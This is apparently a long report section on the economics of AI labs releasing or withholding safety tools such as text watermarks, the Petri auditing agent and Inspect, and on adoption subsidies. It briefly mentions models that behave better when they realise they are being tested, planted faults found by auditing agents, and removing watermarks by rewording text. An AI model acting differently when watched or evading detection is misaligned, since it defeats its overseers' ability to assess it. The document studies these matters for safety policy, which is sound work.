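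A supplier's watermark can't stop someone from rewording the marked text with a model on their own computer, which Infostart says can remove the watermark almost completely. The Act doesn't exempt open-source systems, but a regulator can't easily check what a private user does with a downloaded copy.

### Who gets to check

A watermark helps a teacher or a newspaper only if they can test for it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the code requires suppliers to offer a detector, normally free, and to give researchers, journalists, fact-checkers and regulators unrestricted access. OpenAI at first offered much narrower access, taking applications from researchers and expert organisations and deciding case by case, because of the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. Anthropic planned a free detection service for users and third parties, but Mynavi News reported in August that it was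 still under consideration.

Limited access protects people from careless accusations and makes it harder for cheats to edit a text until it passes. It also postpones most of the public benefit, because few of the people who might want to check a text can do so yet. Meanwhile, customers already face the drawbacks of having marks in their text.

Even with open access, someone who doesn't know which chatbot produced a text would have to try each company's detector. The code's February 2027 deadline is meant to solve this. Companies could pass queries to one another, put a readable label in the text that points to the right detector, or build a shared detector. But combining detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten companies each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag a human-written essay nearly 10% of the time. To bring that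 back to 1%, each company would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 0.1%, and its detector would then miss more marked text.

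## Why some labs give safety tools away

OpenAI held back its text watermark for years, but labs have released other safety tools for free within months of first using them. Generosity may explain some of these releases. A lab can also profit from giving a tool away, so even managers who cared only about profit would have a reason to do it.

### What the publisher gets back

In 2002, the economist Justin Johnson modelled open-source software as a public good that its users supply. Each programmer knows how much they would value a program and how much effort it would take them to write, and decides whether to write it without knowing what the others will do. Once anyone writes it, everyone can use it. The programmers who value the program most relative to the effort write it, because they would rather write it themselves than risk going without. Open-source software can therefore exist without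 generous programmers, as long as a few people want it enough to do the work.

The same reasoning explains why some useful tools never get written. Suppose a tool costs 5 to write and its value to each lab is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. A lab on its own would write the tool if its value were above 5. With two labs, each writes it only if its value is above 10, and with ten labs, only if its value is above about 17. The chance that nobody writes it is 25% in all three cases, because each additional lab makes the others less likely to write the tool, by just enough to offset the chance that the new lab writes it.

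The programmers in Johnson's model want the program for their own use. A lab that already uses a safety tool in-house has met that need, so it has to gain something from publishing the tool. In 2003, Dietmar Harhoff, Joachim Henkel and Eric von Hippel studied why firms reveal inventions to competitors without charge, a practice they called free revealing. In their model, an inventor profits from free revealing when others will improve the invention substantially, when the inventor doesn't compete closely with the firms that copy it, and when the invention suits the inventor's needs better than those firms' needs. Auditing software fits these conditions fairly well. Outsiders can think of tests that the lab missed, and customers rarely choose a chatbot because of the software used to test it.

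Free revealing, in which firms share their innovations without charge, predates software. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) mentions the ironmakers of Britain's Cleveland district, who exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces in the nineteenth century. They worked by trial and error, so each firm learned faster when all of them shared results.

AI developers also hope outsiders will improve the tools they release. When Anthropic published Petri, it asked users for bug reports, code and case studies, and particularly wanted to hear about results that didn't hold up. The clearest evidence that such help arrives comes from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free toolkit for testing AI models. The institute, a government body, had accepted work from more than 240 contributors by June 2026, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

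Publishing a tool also advertises its makers' skill. Anthropic's announcement of Petri's predecessors ended by saying that the company was hiring people to build more of them. This is weak evidence about motive, since a job advertisement is easy to add. A lab may also gain influence over standards. Allaire (2024), in *Case study*, wrote that open publication made the UK institute a "thought leader" and influenced the practices that others follow. Allaire led the work on Inspect, so he was describing his own project's success.

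The last reward for releasing a safety tool is trust, since a lab that tests its models with private software asks outsiders to take its word for the results. In Anthropic's first published trial of Petri, on 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-5 for the safest behaviour. Readers had reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had written the test. But it had used five models from three companies as testers and scorers, and it disclosed slight signs that some scorers favoured their own company's models. GPT-5, for example, gave OpenAI's models better marks than the other scorers did. Because Anthropic had released Petri, anyone who doubted the ranking could run the tests again with different scorers.

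Outside improvements count towards *V*, and the other rewards count towards *a*.

### When companies publish their models

Habibi has gathered evidence on a related decision, whether to publish a language model's weights. A company usually gives up more by publishing a good model than by publishing a safety tool, because it can sell access to the model.

Habibi compared each of 86 models with the best open model at the time, using their scores on a standard multiple-choice test. Every 10 points of lead, on a 100-point scale, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point drop in the chance that the developer published the model. The model's score itself mattered very little once he accounted for the lead. This is expected if *b* grows with the lead, since a rival gains little from a model only slightly better than one it can already get for free.

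Companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than other organisations to publish. However, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to publish than other companies, which brought them roughly level with the non-profits. Habibi argues that these three gain more when outsiders develop a model further, because they have many products that a better model would improve. His theory also predicts that a company with nearly all the uses for a model would keep it private, because outsiders could add little to the work of its own staff. Comparing three large companies with the rest can't test that prediction.

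He also looked for signs that publication encourages outside work. Meta made its LLaMA model available to researchers in February 2023. Over the following weeks, about 6,400 language model researchers became more active on GitHub, a code-sharing site, relative to about 4,800 people who worked on software unrelated to AI. Interest in language models was already growing fast, and Habibi had no direct record of who used LLaMA, so he is cautious about calling this an effect of the release.

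If safety tools follow the same pattern, a lab will publish a classifier that is slightly better than the free alternatives but keep a much better one private. The public would then not get the tools that could help it most.

### Taking turns

Labs that face each other repeatedly could take turns, as pairs of players did in experiments. Suppose two labs do this, and both stop sharing for good if either withholds a tool when its turn comes. A lab gets *V* − *c* − *b* on its own turn and *V* + *b* on its rival's. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab gives a payoff one turn away.

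A lab that withholds its tool gets nothing from then on. If it releases, its payoff over this turn and the next is

(*V* − *c* − *b*) + δ(*V* + *b*).

Every later pair of turns brings the same amount again, discounted further. Sharing therefore lasts when this sum is at least 0.

With *V* at 20, *c* at 5 and *b* at 20, a lab loses 5 when it releases a tool and gains 40 when its rival does. It keeps sharing if −5 + 40δ is at least 0, so δ must be at least 0.125. At a yearly discount rate of 0.1, δ falls that low only if the turns are about 21 years apart. In the one-off game, neither lab would release a tool with *b* at 20. Stronger competition, meaning a higher *b*, makes sharing harder. δ must be at least 0.5 if *b* is 50, and at least about 0.71 if *b* is 100.

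Impatience alone is therefore unlikely to stop two well-matched labs from sharing. But δ must also account for the chance that there is no next turn. If a lab weights next year's payoff at 0.9 but sees only a 10% chance that its rival will have anything to offer, δ is 0.09, which is too low to sustain sharing.

The labs must also have tools of similar value. Suppose the leading lab still loses 5 by releasing a tool, but its rival's tools are weaker, each worth only 4 to the leader. The leader then never recovers its loss, however patient it is. This gives a lab that is far ahead another reason to keep its tools private, besides the advantage that releasing them would give its rival.

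The calculation assumes that each lab can see when the other withholds a tool, but in practice the rival may never find out. If δ is 0.5, a lab still does better by sharing as long as the chance of getting caught withholding is at least 20%. If δ is 0.25, the chance has to be nearly 50%.

Turns when a lab has no tool ready to share are harder to deal with. Suppose this happens on one turn in four, and both labs treat an empty turn as a breach. The first empty turn comes on the fourth turn on average, and sharing then ends even though nobody cheated. If the labs excuse empty turns, either can cheat unnoticed.

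Two labs can avoid this difficulty by exchanging things that both can check. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that each company relaxed some of its filters so the other's tests could run, and that both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models and improved its testing tools by trying them on OpenAI's models. Neither company had to trust the other to repay a favour years later. But exchanging access and results is easier than handing over the tools themselves, and a single pilot doesn't show that labs will make such exchanges regularly.

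### Petri's route out of Anthropic

Petri grew out of software that Anthropic wrote to assess Claude 4, the model family it launched in May 2025. The software used an AI agent to hold hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks et al., 2025), published on 24 July, described this agent and two others. In a trial, the agent that led to Petri found 7 of the 10 faults that researchers had planted in test models, but a person still had to read many transcripts to pick out the real problems. That month Anthropic published a working copy of one of the other agents, but only the prompts for this one.

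The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Petri and used it to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released it publicly on 6 October 2025, with 111 scenarios for testers to start from, at least four and a half months after the first known use of the earlier agent. Part of that time evidently went into fixing early versions, which asked leading questions, set up obviously artificial situations, or gave up after a single refusal. The finished tool saved a lot of work. In one case, Anthropic's researchers recreated in about 15 minutes a test that had originally taken them more than an afternoon to build.

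Anthropic first released Petri without a filter that it had already used in its own assessment of Sonnet 4.5. The filter rejected unrealistic moves by the testing agent, since a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual. Version 2.0, released on 22 January 2026, included a similar filter. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that this filter and a set of rewritten scenarios together cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. A lab can therefore publish a tool quickly and still keep a useful part of it in-house for several months.

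Version 2.0 also added 70 scenarios, and Anthropic asked outsiders to contribute more. Scenarios suit outside contributors because anyone can write one without understanding the rest of the program. Johnson found that dividing software into pieces that people can write separately increases development only if enough programmers are available, so Anthropic's request might have achieved little for a tool with few users.

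Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer on 8 May. Meridian Labs knew the software well because its founder, J.J. Allaire, had created Inspect, which Petri runs on. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

The transfer made Petri's results look more neutral and freed Anthropic from leading the development of a tool that needs constant upkeep. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it also benefits from version 3.0, which came out with the transfer. The new version has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software a model would have in real use.

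Petri is a favourable case for free revealing because Anthropic gains useful outside contributions and credibility with little risk of losing customers. However, nearly all the dates and explanations come from Anthropic, and a company is unlikely to announce that it delayed a release to keep an advantage.

### How long other tools took

Petri's history is unusually well documented. In the table below, a blank means no reliable date is public. The SynthID dates are for its text watermark, which Google announced in May 2024.

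| Tool | First known internal use | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri (Anthropic) | By May 2025, as an earlier agent | 6 October 2025 | At least 4½ months |
| SynthID for text (Google) | May 2024 | October 2024 | About 5 months |
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | | 10 May 2024 | |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | | 29 October 2025 | |
| LlamaFirewall (Meta) | | April 2025 | |

The release date for Inspect comes from the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), although the UK AI Security Institute lists its own post about the release under 21 April. Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* records that the software's code repository was created on 14 November 2023, just under six months before the release. This is the earliest trace of Inspect, but it doesn't prove that anyone was using it by then.

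Inspect is still a helpful comparison because the institute doesn't sell AI, so it has no customers to lose. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, called the release an "effort to contribute back" to the open-source projects that had inspired Inspect. But the code was already about six months old, and the minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, had to approve its release. A five-month gap at a company could have equally ordinary causes.

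For gpt-oss-safeguard, even a complete set of dates would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI published new models and kept Safety Reasoner, the internal tool they imitate, to itself. The new models still beat a version of GPT-5, a much larger model that OpenAI sells, when they had to apply several policies at once. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger one got every label right in 46.3% of these cases and the smaller one in 43.6%. TechInformed reported that ROOST, the chat service Discord and two other organisations had given early feedback.

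LlamaFirewall is a set of filters that protect AI agents from hidden malicious instructions and unsafe code. The theory predicts that labs publish auditing software sooner than classifiers of similar quality. This cannot be checked here because the classifiers, LlamaFirewall and gpt-oss-safeguard, have no public start dates.

### The DeepMind embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become more reluctant to share its research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts that seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's competitive edge. DeepMind reportedly delayed generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months.

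At a discount rate of 0.1, a six-month delay reduces a paper's value by about 5%, or more if the method will soon be out of date. Never publishing the paper is a greater loss. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

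Competition easily explains why a company would hide its own models' faults, but it is less obvious why Google would protect OpenAI. The Financial Times reported a concern that publishing the work would look like hostile tit-for-tat. If so, repeated dealings between labs can encourage them to stay silent as well as to share. Each lab keeps quiet about faults in the other's models to avoid retaliation, and users of both aren't warned. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced this risk by agreeing to their joint exercise beforehand and showing each other the results before publication.

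Google DeepMind responded that its policy changes would still let its teams publish and contribute to wider research. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind doesn't block papers about security flaws, but gives the affected company time to fix a flaw first. Both accounts could be partly true, because a scientist whose paper was delayed while a rival fixed a flaw might think it had been blocked.

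The reported embargo applied to papers, and it doesn't show that Google delayed any safety software. Google opened its SynthID detector to the first testers the following month. But research on a model's weaknesses is often the first step towards a tool that finds them, so if a paper goes unpublished, outsiders may build the tool later or never.

### Why nobody can count the withheld tools

Only published tools have a release date, so an average of the known gaps leaves out every tool that labs are still holding back. This selection problem can hide a very large difference in waiting times. For example, two industries might each have two identical labs that finished 100 tools two years ago. The average wait is 1.67 years in the first industry, where *b* is 0, and 7.5 years in the second, where *b* is 5.

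| | First industry | Second industry |
|---|---|---|
| Tools published so far | About 70 | About 23 |
| Average gap for those tools | About 10 months | About 11½ months |
| Tools still withheld | About 30 | About 77 |

Someone who looked only at the published tools would think the two industries release tools almost equally quickly. Counting those tools wouldn't show which industry shares a larger proportion of what it builds, because the second might have built more. The five-month gaps for Petri and SynthID could therefore come from an industry that shares nearly everything or very little.

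Bowman and colleagues, writing as insiders, say that companies do a "significant fraction" of the work on alignment evaluations internally and either don't publish it or publish it after significant delays, but they give no figures. Leaks reveal a few more cases, such as OpenAI's watermark, but reporters mostly hear about tools that people inside a company are arguing over, so they wouldn't hear about a tool that everyone had forgotten.

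To measure the problem, an outsider would need a list of the safety tools each lab uses, including unpublished ones, and the date each first worked. Companies already disclose a little of this in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Outsiders know about the delay before Petri's release only because Anthropic described the earlier agent in the Claude 4 system card, months before it had anything to release.

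## How released tools spread, and what adoption subsidies do

A published safety tool protects people only once other organisations adopt it. Even when a rival's tool is free to obtain, a lab may not use it because using it costs too much or because too few other labs use it.

### What a free tool costs

A lab has to fit a released tool to its own systems and purposes. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes adapting Petri, Anthropic's free auditing software. Petri normally lets the model that runs the test go back and try a different approach. The researchers switched this off so that each test produced a single transcript, which was easier to measure. They discarded 32 of the 181 test instructions supplied with Petri 2.0 because some didn't work with single transcripts, some triggered content filters, and others needed an unavailable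 feature or had nothing to do with realism. To save money, they ran one set of experiments on a random 50 of the remaining 149. When they tested a coding agent, they used only the 12 instructions that suited it best, plus 12 reworded versions. A company would also have to train staff and decide what to do about a bad result.

Some tools make products slower or less convenient. A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it adds a delay and sometimes blocks harmless requests. If a chatbot handles ten million messages a day and its filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, 10,000 harmless messages go unanswered every day. The company hears about these from its users but rarely learns of the accidents the filter prevented.

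The benefit of an auditing tool can be unclear because its results depend on how people use it. Researchers sometimes give the auditor outside material to make its test scenarios more realistic, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the auditor's success in drawing out bad behaviour can depend on that material. A lab that sees less deception in its new model may therefore not know whether the model improved or the test changed.

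Besides doubts about its neutrality, labs have practical reasons to hesitate to adopt a competitor's tool. The competitor might stop maintaining it, and if the tool runs on the competitor's servers, the lab may have to send its customers' data there.

### Why labs adopt at different times

New technologies usually spread gradually, even when most firms eventually use them. One explanation is that some firms gain more from them than others. If a tool costs 4 to install, a lab that gains 6 from it will install it now, while a lab that gains 3 will wait until the cost falls below 3. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would lead the second lab to install it now.

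Firms also learn from earlier users, so doubt about whether a tool works can delay its adoption as well as its release. Suppose a tool costs 4 to install, has an even chance of working, and is worth 10 if it does. A lab that installs it now gains 1 on average. If another lab will try it first and report the result within a year, the lab does better to wait. It can then install the tool only if it works, which gives it an even chance of gaining 6, so waiting is worth 3, or about 2.7 in today's money. An independent trial with published results could end the wait without paying any lab to adopt.

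Identical firms with perfect information may still adopt a new technology at different times. Reinganum's *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (1981) showed that this happens when a cost-saving technology is worth less to a firm the more of its competitors already have it. The result holds even with infinitely many firms. In her two-firm version, *On the diffusion of new technology*, the first firm to adopt can make substantial profits at the other's expense.

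For example, suppose a filter wins customers worth 3 a year to the first lab but only 1.5 a year to the second. The cost of installing it falls continuously at 20% a year. With interest at 10%, waiting saves each lab about 30% of the cost per year. The first lab installs the filter when the cost reaches 10, because waiting then saves 3 a year, the same amount the filter would gain it. The second waits until the cost reaches 5, about three and a half years later.

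Reinganum assumed that firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if firms can respond to each other instead, they may adopt together at a late date.

### When every lab waits for the others

Some tools become more valuable as more labs use them. A shared database of attacks has more entries if more labs contribute, and a common test lets outsiders compare more models. Suppose adopting such a tool costs each of four labs 4, and each user's benefit is 1.5 times the number of users.

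| Labs using the tool | Benefit to each user | Net gain to each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

If all four labs adopt, they gain 8 in total. But a lab that considers only the current number of users won't adopt, because it would lose 2.5.

Labs that think ahead might escape this trap. If three labs have adopted, the fourth will too, since it gains 2. The third lab can foresee this, so it adopts once two others have. The second adopts after the first because it expects the third and fourth to follow, and the first adopts because it expects all three to follow. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry doesn't get stuck with an inferior standard when firms have the same preferences and complete information. It can get stuck when information is incomplete, a problem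 they call excess inertia.

A small change in the first lab's confidence that others will follow can decide whether anyone adopts the tool. In the four-lab example, the first lab breaks even if it expects about 1.7 others to follow on average. If it thinks each of the other three has a 50% chance of following, it expects 1.5 followers and a loss of 0.25, so it waits. At 60%, it expects 1.8 followers and a gain of 0.2, so it adopts the tool.

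Farrell and Saloner found that communication solves only part of the problem. A lab can say it will adopt the tool if two others do, but its rivals may doubt that it has set aside the staff to do so. A signed contract with a supplier would be more convincing.

### Paying the first users

If the four labs consider only current users, a funder can start adoption by paying the first lab 2.5 and the second 1. The third lab then sees two users and adopts without payment, because it would gain 0.5 as the third user. The fourth follows. The funder spends 3.5, or slightly more if the first two labs are to come out ahead by adopting, and the four labs together gain 8 before counting the payments. Paying all four labs 2.5 would cost 10 and lead to the same adoption.

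A subsidy that stops too soon can be worse than none. If the funder pays the first lab 2.5 and then runs out of money, the second lab still expects to lose 1 and doesn't adopt the tool. The first lab has then spent 4 on a tool that is worth only 1.5 to it.

A guarantee could be cheaper. The funder could promise to cover the losses of any lab that adopts the tool if too few others follow. Labs would then risk nothing by adopting, and if all four did, the funder would pay nothing. If only two adopted, it would owe them 1 each. The guarantee works only if labs trust the funder to pay and agree on what counts as using the tool.

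Labs may also delay adoption to collect a promised subsidy. Suppose a lab would gain 1 by adopting a tool today, and a funder announces a payment of 3 to any lab that adopts it from next year. Waiting is worth about 3.6 in today's money, so the lab waits when it would otherwise have adopted at once. The funder can prevent this by also paying labs that adopt before the scheme begins, but then it pays some labs for what they would have done anyway.

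Much of a subsidy can go to labs that would have adopted the tool anyway. Suppose six of ten labs would adopt a tool without help, and a payment of 1 each would persuade two more. A funder that can't tell the two groups apart pays all eight labs, so it spends 8 to gain two users. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in Malawi by Ricker-Gilbert and colleagues, who found that subsidised fertiliser partly replaced fertiliser that farmers would have bought commercially.

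### When sellers raise their prices

A company that sells a subsidised product can keep part of the subsidy by charging more. *Subsidizing a New Technology* (Sadana and Zaccour, 2024) models a government that subsidises electric cars and a single company that makes them. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. It is called an "impulse" game because the government can change the subsidy only on certain dates. The company can change its price at any time.

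The government wants to reach a sales target by a deadline as cheaply as possible, and the company wants to maximise its profit over a longer period. Sales rise as the price falls and as more people own the car. Each car costs less to make as the company gains experience. Buyers respond to the current price and don't wait for a better subsidy.

In the main numerical example, the government sets a subsidy of 0, 5, 10 or 15 per car at the start and can change it in year 5. It needs total sales of 40 by year 10, and sales would fall short without a subsidy. Its cheapest plan is to pay 15, slightly more than a quarter of the car's price, for the first five years and nothing afterwards.

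The company charges more during the subsidised years than it would without the subsidy, but buyers still pay less than they would without it. In the model, a company that cared only about today's sales would raise its price by half the subsidy. This company also cares about future sales, which gives it a reason to keep the price down. The scheme costs the government 1,028, and the company's profit rises by 923, from 1,638 to 2,561, partly because it sells more cars.

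Raising the target from 36 to 44 increases the government's cost about sixfold, from 317 to 1,914. The government spends less if it can set the subsidy more than once. It spends 1,473 if it can set the subsidy only once, and 801 if it can do so on three dates.

Studies of real schemes also found higher prices. Germany paid people €2,500 to replace an old car after the 2008 recession. Kaul and colleagues, cited by Sadana and Zaccour, found that subsidised buyers paid slightly more than buyers who didn't qualify. In Spain, Jiménez and colleagues found that manufacturers raised prices by €600 on average after the government announced a similar scheme. In the United States, Collinson and Ganong, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that a general increase in the value of rent vouchers raised rents but did little to improve homes or neighbourhoods.

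A subsidy for using a paid detection service may lead the seller to raise its price, particularly if only the company that applied a watermark can detect it. This is less likely with a grant for installing free safety software, because its makers don't charge for it.

### When a subsidy reduces use

Xu and colleagues show that a subsidy can even reduce use. In their two-period setup, an AI developer supplies a model to a company that builds an application on it, and a rival developer arrives in the second period. The first developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to make its model. A more open model costs the company less to adapt but also makes switching to the rival easier. Experience with the first developer's model makes staying cheaper.

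The government pays the customer a fixed amount for each unit of use. For some values, this makes the developer switch from a low fee and a fairly open model to a high fee and a more closed one. The fee then rises by more than the subsidy. In the paper's illustration, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. Its formulas give these results when *k*, which measures how much experience lowers the cost of staying, is 0.185:

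| | Without subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| First-period fee after subsidy | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Use in the first period | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Use in the second period | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| First developer's profit | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Customer's profit | 25.2 | 22.2 |

The government spends 5.1, and the customer it meant to help ends up 3 worse off.

In this illustration, however, the switch happens only if *k* is between about 0.180 and 0.187, out of an allowed range of zero to roughly 0.25. When *k* is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy leads the developer to open its model fully, and everyone gains, before counting the government's spending. At other values, the developer keeps the same strategy and the subsidy increases use. The abstract of an earlier version said that the developer could capture a subsidy entirely, but the revised paper claims only that a subsidy can backfire under certain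 conditions.

The model also restricts the developer to two fees, so any increase has to be large. Xu and colleagues leave open what would happen if the developer could choose any fee. They suggest that a funder consider conditions on both price and openness, because a developer that can't raise its fee might make its own model harder to adapt instead. They haven't tested such conditions. A safety tool whose code is already public is less vulnerable to such changes, although its developer could still stop publishing improvements.

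### Whether rivals believe the evidence

Subsidies don't help if labs distrust the tool or its results. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examines this problem with two competing labs. Each lab has a private system that warns of AI risks, and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab may dismiss its rival's warning because it suspects the rival has exaggerated the danger to slow it down.

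In the model, labs may set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. A lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence can also make its rival trust shared evidence less. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

An invented example shows why verification matters. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. It expects a lab to issue a warning whenever the danger is real, and half the time when it isn't. A warning then raises the rival's estimate to 33%. If the rival could check the evidence, and this cut the chance of a warning when there is no danger from 50% to 5%, the same warning would raise its estimate to 83%.

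The same reasoning applies to shared auditing tools. A lab that doubts a competitor's report about its model can rerun a public test only if it has the exact settings and any background material the auditor received. Handing the tool to a neutral owner doesn't reveal those details.

Believing a warning may not be enough to change what a lab does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AI race, considers a limited disaster that convinces labs that the danger is greater than they thought. If the winner still takes nearly everything, the labs keep racing. The disaster changes the outcome only if it leads to a change in the payoffs, such as legal liability. By analogy, a lab could accept that a competitor's filter works and still leave it out because it would slow the lab's product.

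Greater transparency can also encourage waiting. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms in a dangerous race, at intermediate levels of trust, more transparency may first destroy cooperation, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Further transparency may then restore cooperation once detection is fast enough. A public register of which labs use a safety tool might similarly encourage each lab to wait until its rivals appear on it.

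### Who uses the open tools

Announcing a tool doesn't show that anyone uses it, and a download may lead to only a single trial. There is stronger evidence that Petri is in use, though the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wrote the tool. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models will sabotage AI research, which indicates regular use by a government body.

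Researchers outside Anthropic have also used Petri. *Audit tools of the trade* lists several studies, including an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a broad survey of bad behaviour in AI models. These studies show that Petri works on models from different companies, but not that those companies have adopted it, because outsiders can test a model without its developer's help.

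Anthropic named no rival developer among Petri's users when it announced Petri 3.0. Rivals may use it without saying so, or may have built similar software. Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own tests in their 2025 joint exercise, so that doesn't show whether rivals use Petri either.

The evidence of adoption by a competitor is better for Google's SynthID watermark, because anyone with access to the detector can check OpenAI's images for the mark. Auditing happens inside a company, so outsiders depend on what it discloses. Petri results in a rival's system cards for several models in a row, with the version and settings used, would be good evidence of routine use.

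## Payments, agreements and rules that change the release date

A government or charity that wants a safety tool published sooner can offer a payment, *s*, to the lab that releases it. In the two-lab example with *b* at 5 and no other reward, *s* replaces *a* in the formula for the release rate.

| Payment offered | Average wait (years) | Labs' combined gain, before the payment | Expected cost to the funder |
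|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 26.3 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 31.1 | 8.9 |
| 15 | None | 35 | 15 |

The last two columns are in today's money.

A payment of 5 covers the direct cost of release, but the labs still wait more than three years. Getting them to release immediately takes a payment of 15, three times the direct cost, because the competitive loss counts twice. If the payment is above 15, the labs start to race and may publish a tool before it is ready.

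Each increase in the payment achieves less than the one before. An offer of 5 costs the funder 3.8 on average and adds 6.3 to the labs' combined gain. Raising the offer from 10 to 15 costs another 6.1 and adds only 3.9. The larger offer can still be good value if the public benefits too. If the public would gain 1,000 from the tool, removing the last 15 months of delay saves about 111 of that gain.

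### Paying one lab instead of either

When either lab can claim the payment, each has a reason to let the other claim it. The funder could avoid this by making a single offer to Lab A. If A refuses, the labs return to the waiting game, in which A expects to gain 10. If A accepts, it gets 10 plus the payment. A should therefore accept a payment of 1 and release the tool at once, which saves the funder 14.

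The saving disappears if A doesn't believe the offer is final. If A expects the funder to turn to Lab B next, and expects B to accept, then A expects to get 25 by refusing, so it again wants at least 15. A funder known to be desperate for the tool may struggle to convince A that it won't make a second offer. Asking the labs to bid for the contract doesn't produce the saving either. As long as each lab is sure that one of them will win, it expects to get 25 by losing, so neither bids below 15.

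A funder that offers payment to one named lab must also decide which lab to name. The lab with the fewest customers at risk is the cheapest to persuade, but its version of the tool may not be the best one. The named lab also ends up with less than its rival, 11 compared with 25, so labs that expect such offers might try to look like poor candidates.

### How an announced payment can cause delay

Suppose Lab A is sure that Lab B will not release. A gains 10 by publishing today. If a funder announces that it will start paying 10 next year, A can gain 20 then, which is worth about 18 today, so it waits. A would wait for the same payment if it started any time within 6.9 years, because a gain of 20 received 6.9 years from now is worth 10 today.

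A would wait a year for even an 11% chance of getting the payment, so a public consultation on a possible subsidy could delay tools that labs were about to publish.

As with adoption subsidies, the simplest remedy is to cover releases made before the scheme begins. Another option is a payment that shrinks over time. In the waiting game, an offer that starts at 5 and falls by 1 a year raises each lab's initial release rate from 0.15 to 0.25, because a lab that waits a year now loses part of the payment as well as the interest. But if labs expect the funder to abandon the schedule and raise the offer when nobody responds, they will wait for the higher offer.

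### Grants, prizes and buyouts

A funder can pay for work in advance with a grant or pay for a result with a prize. Suppose a tool would cost 8 to develop and has an even chance of working. A grant of 8 covers the work whether or not the tool succeeds, but the lab may then keep the tool to itself. A prize for open release has to be at least 16 to attract a team with nothing else to gain, but the funder pays only if the tool is released. At a prize of 16, the expected cost is 8, the same as the grant. The prize puts the risk on the developer, which suits a large lab better than a small nonprofit. A funder can also pay part in advance and the rest on publication.

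Grants to people outside the labs can avoid the competitive loss from publishing, since a university team, for example, has no chatbot customers to lose to a rival. But a lab that already has a working tool may respond to the grant by waiting for the outsider to release one. With *b* at 5, the lab gains 10 by releasing its tool, or 20 later if an outsider provides an equivalent, so it would wait up to 6.9 years for an outside release that it considered certain. Such a grant therefore does the most good when no lab has already built the tool.

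The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a large grant scheme for research on keeping AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. The scheme launched on 30 July 2025 and normally offers up to £1 million per grant, with more in some cases (UK government, *The Alignment Project*). On 20 February 2026, the government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund totalled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The government promised a second round in that announcement, but AISI later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely (AISI, *The Alignment Project*).

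AISI's *How to apply* invited projects to develop "mitigations for safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". This covers both early research and software close to release, so the scheme is mainly for tools that nobody has built yet. AISI expects grant holders to report progress against financial and other targets and to attend regular meetings, which helps a funder check that the work is going ahead. To change a release date, a grant agreement also has to specify what the recipient must publish and when.

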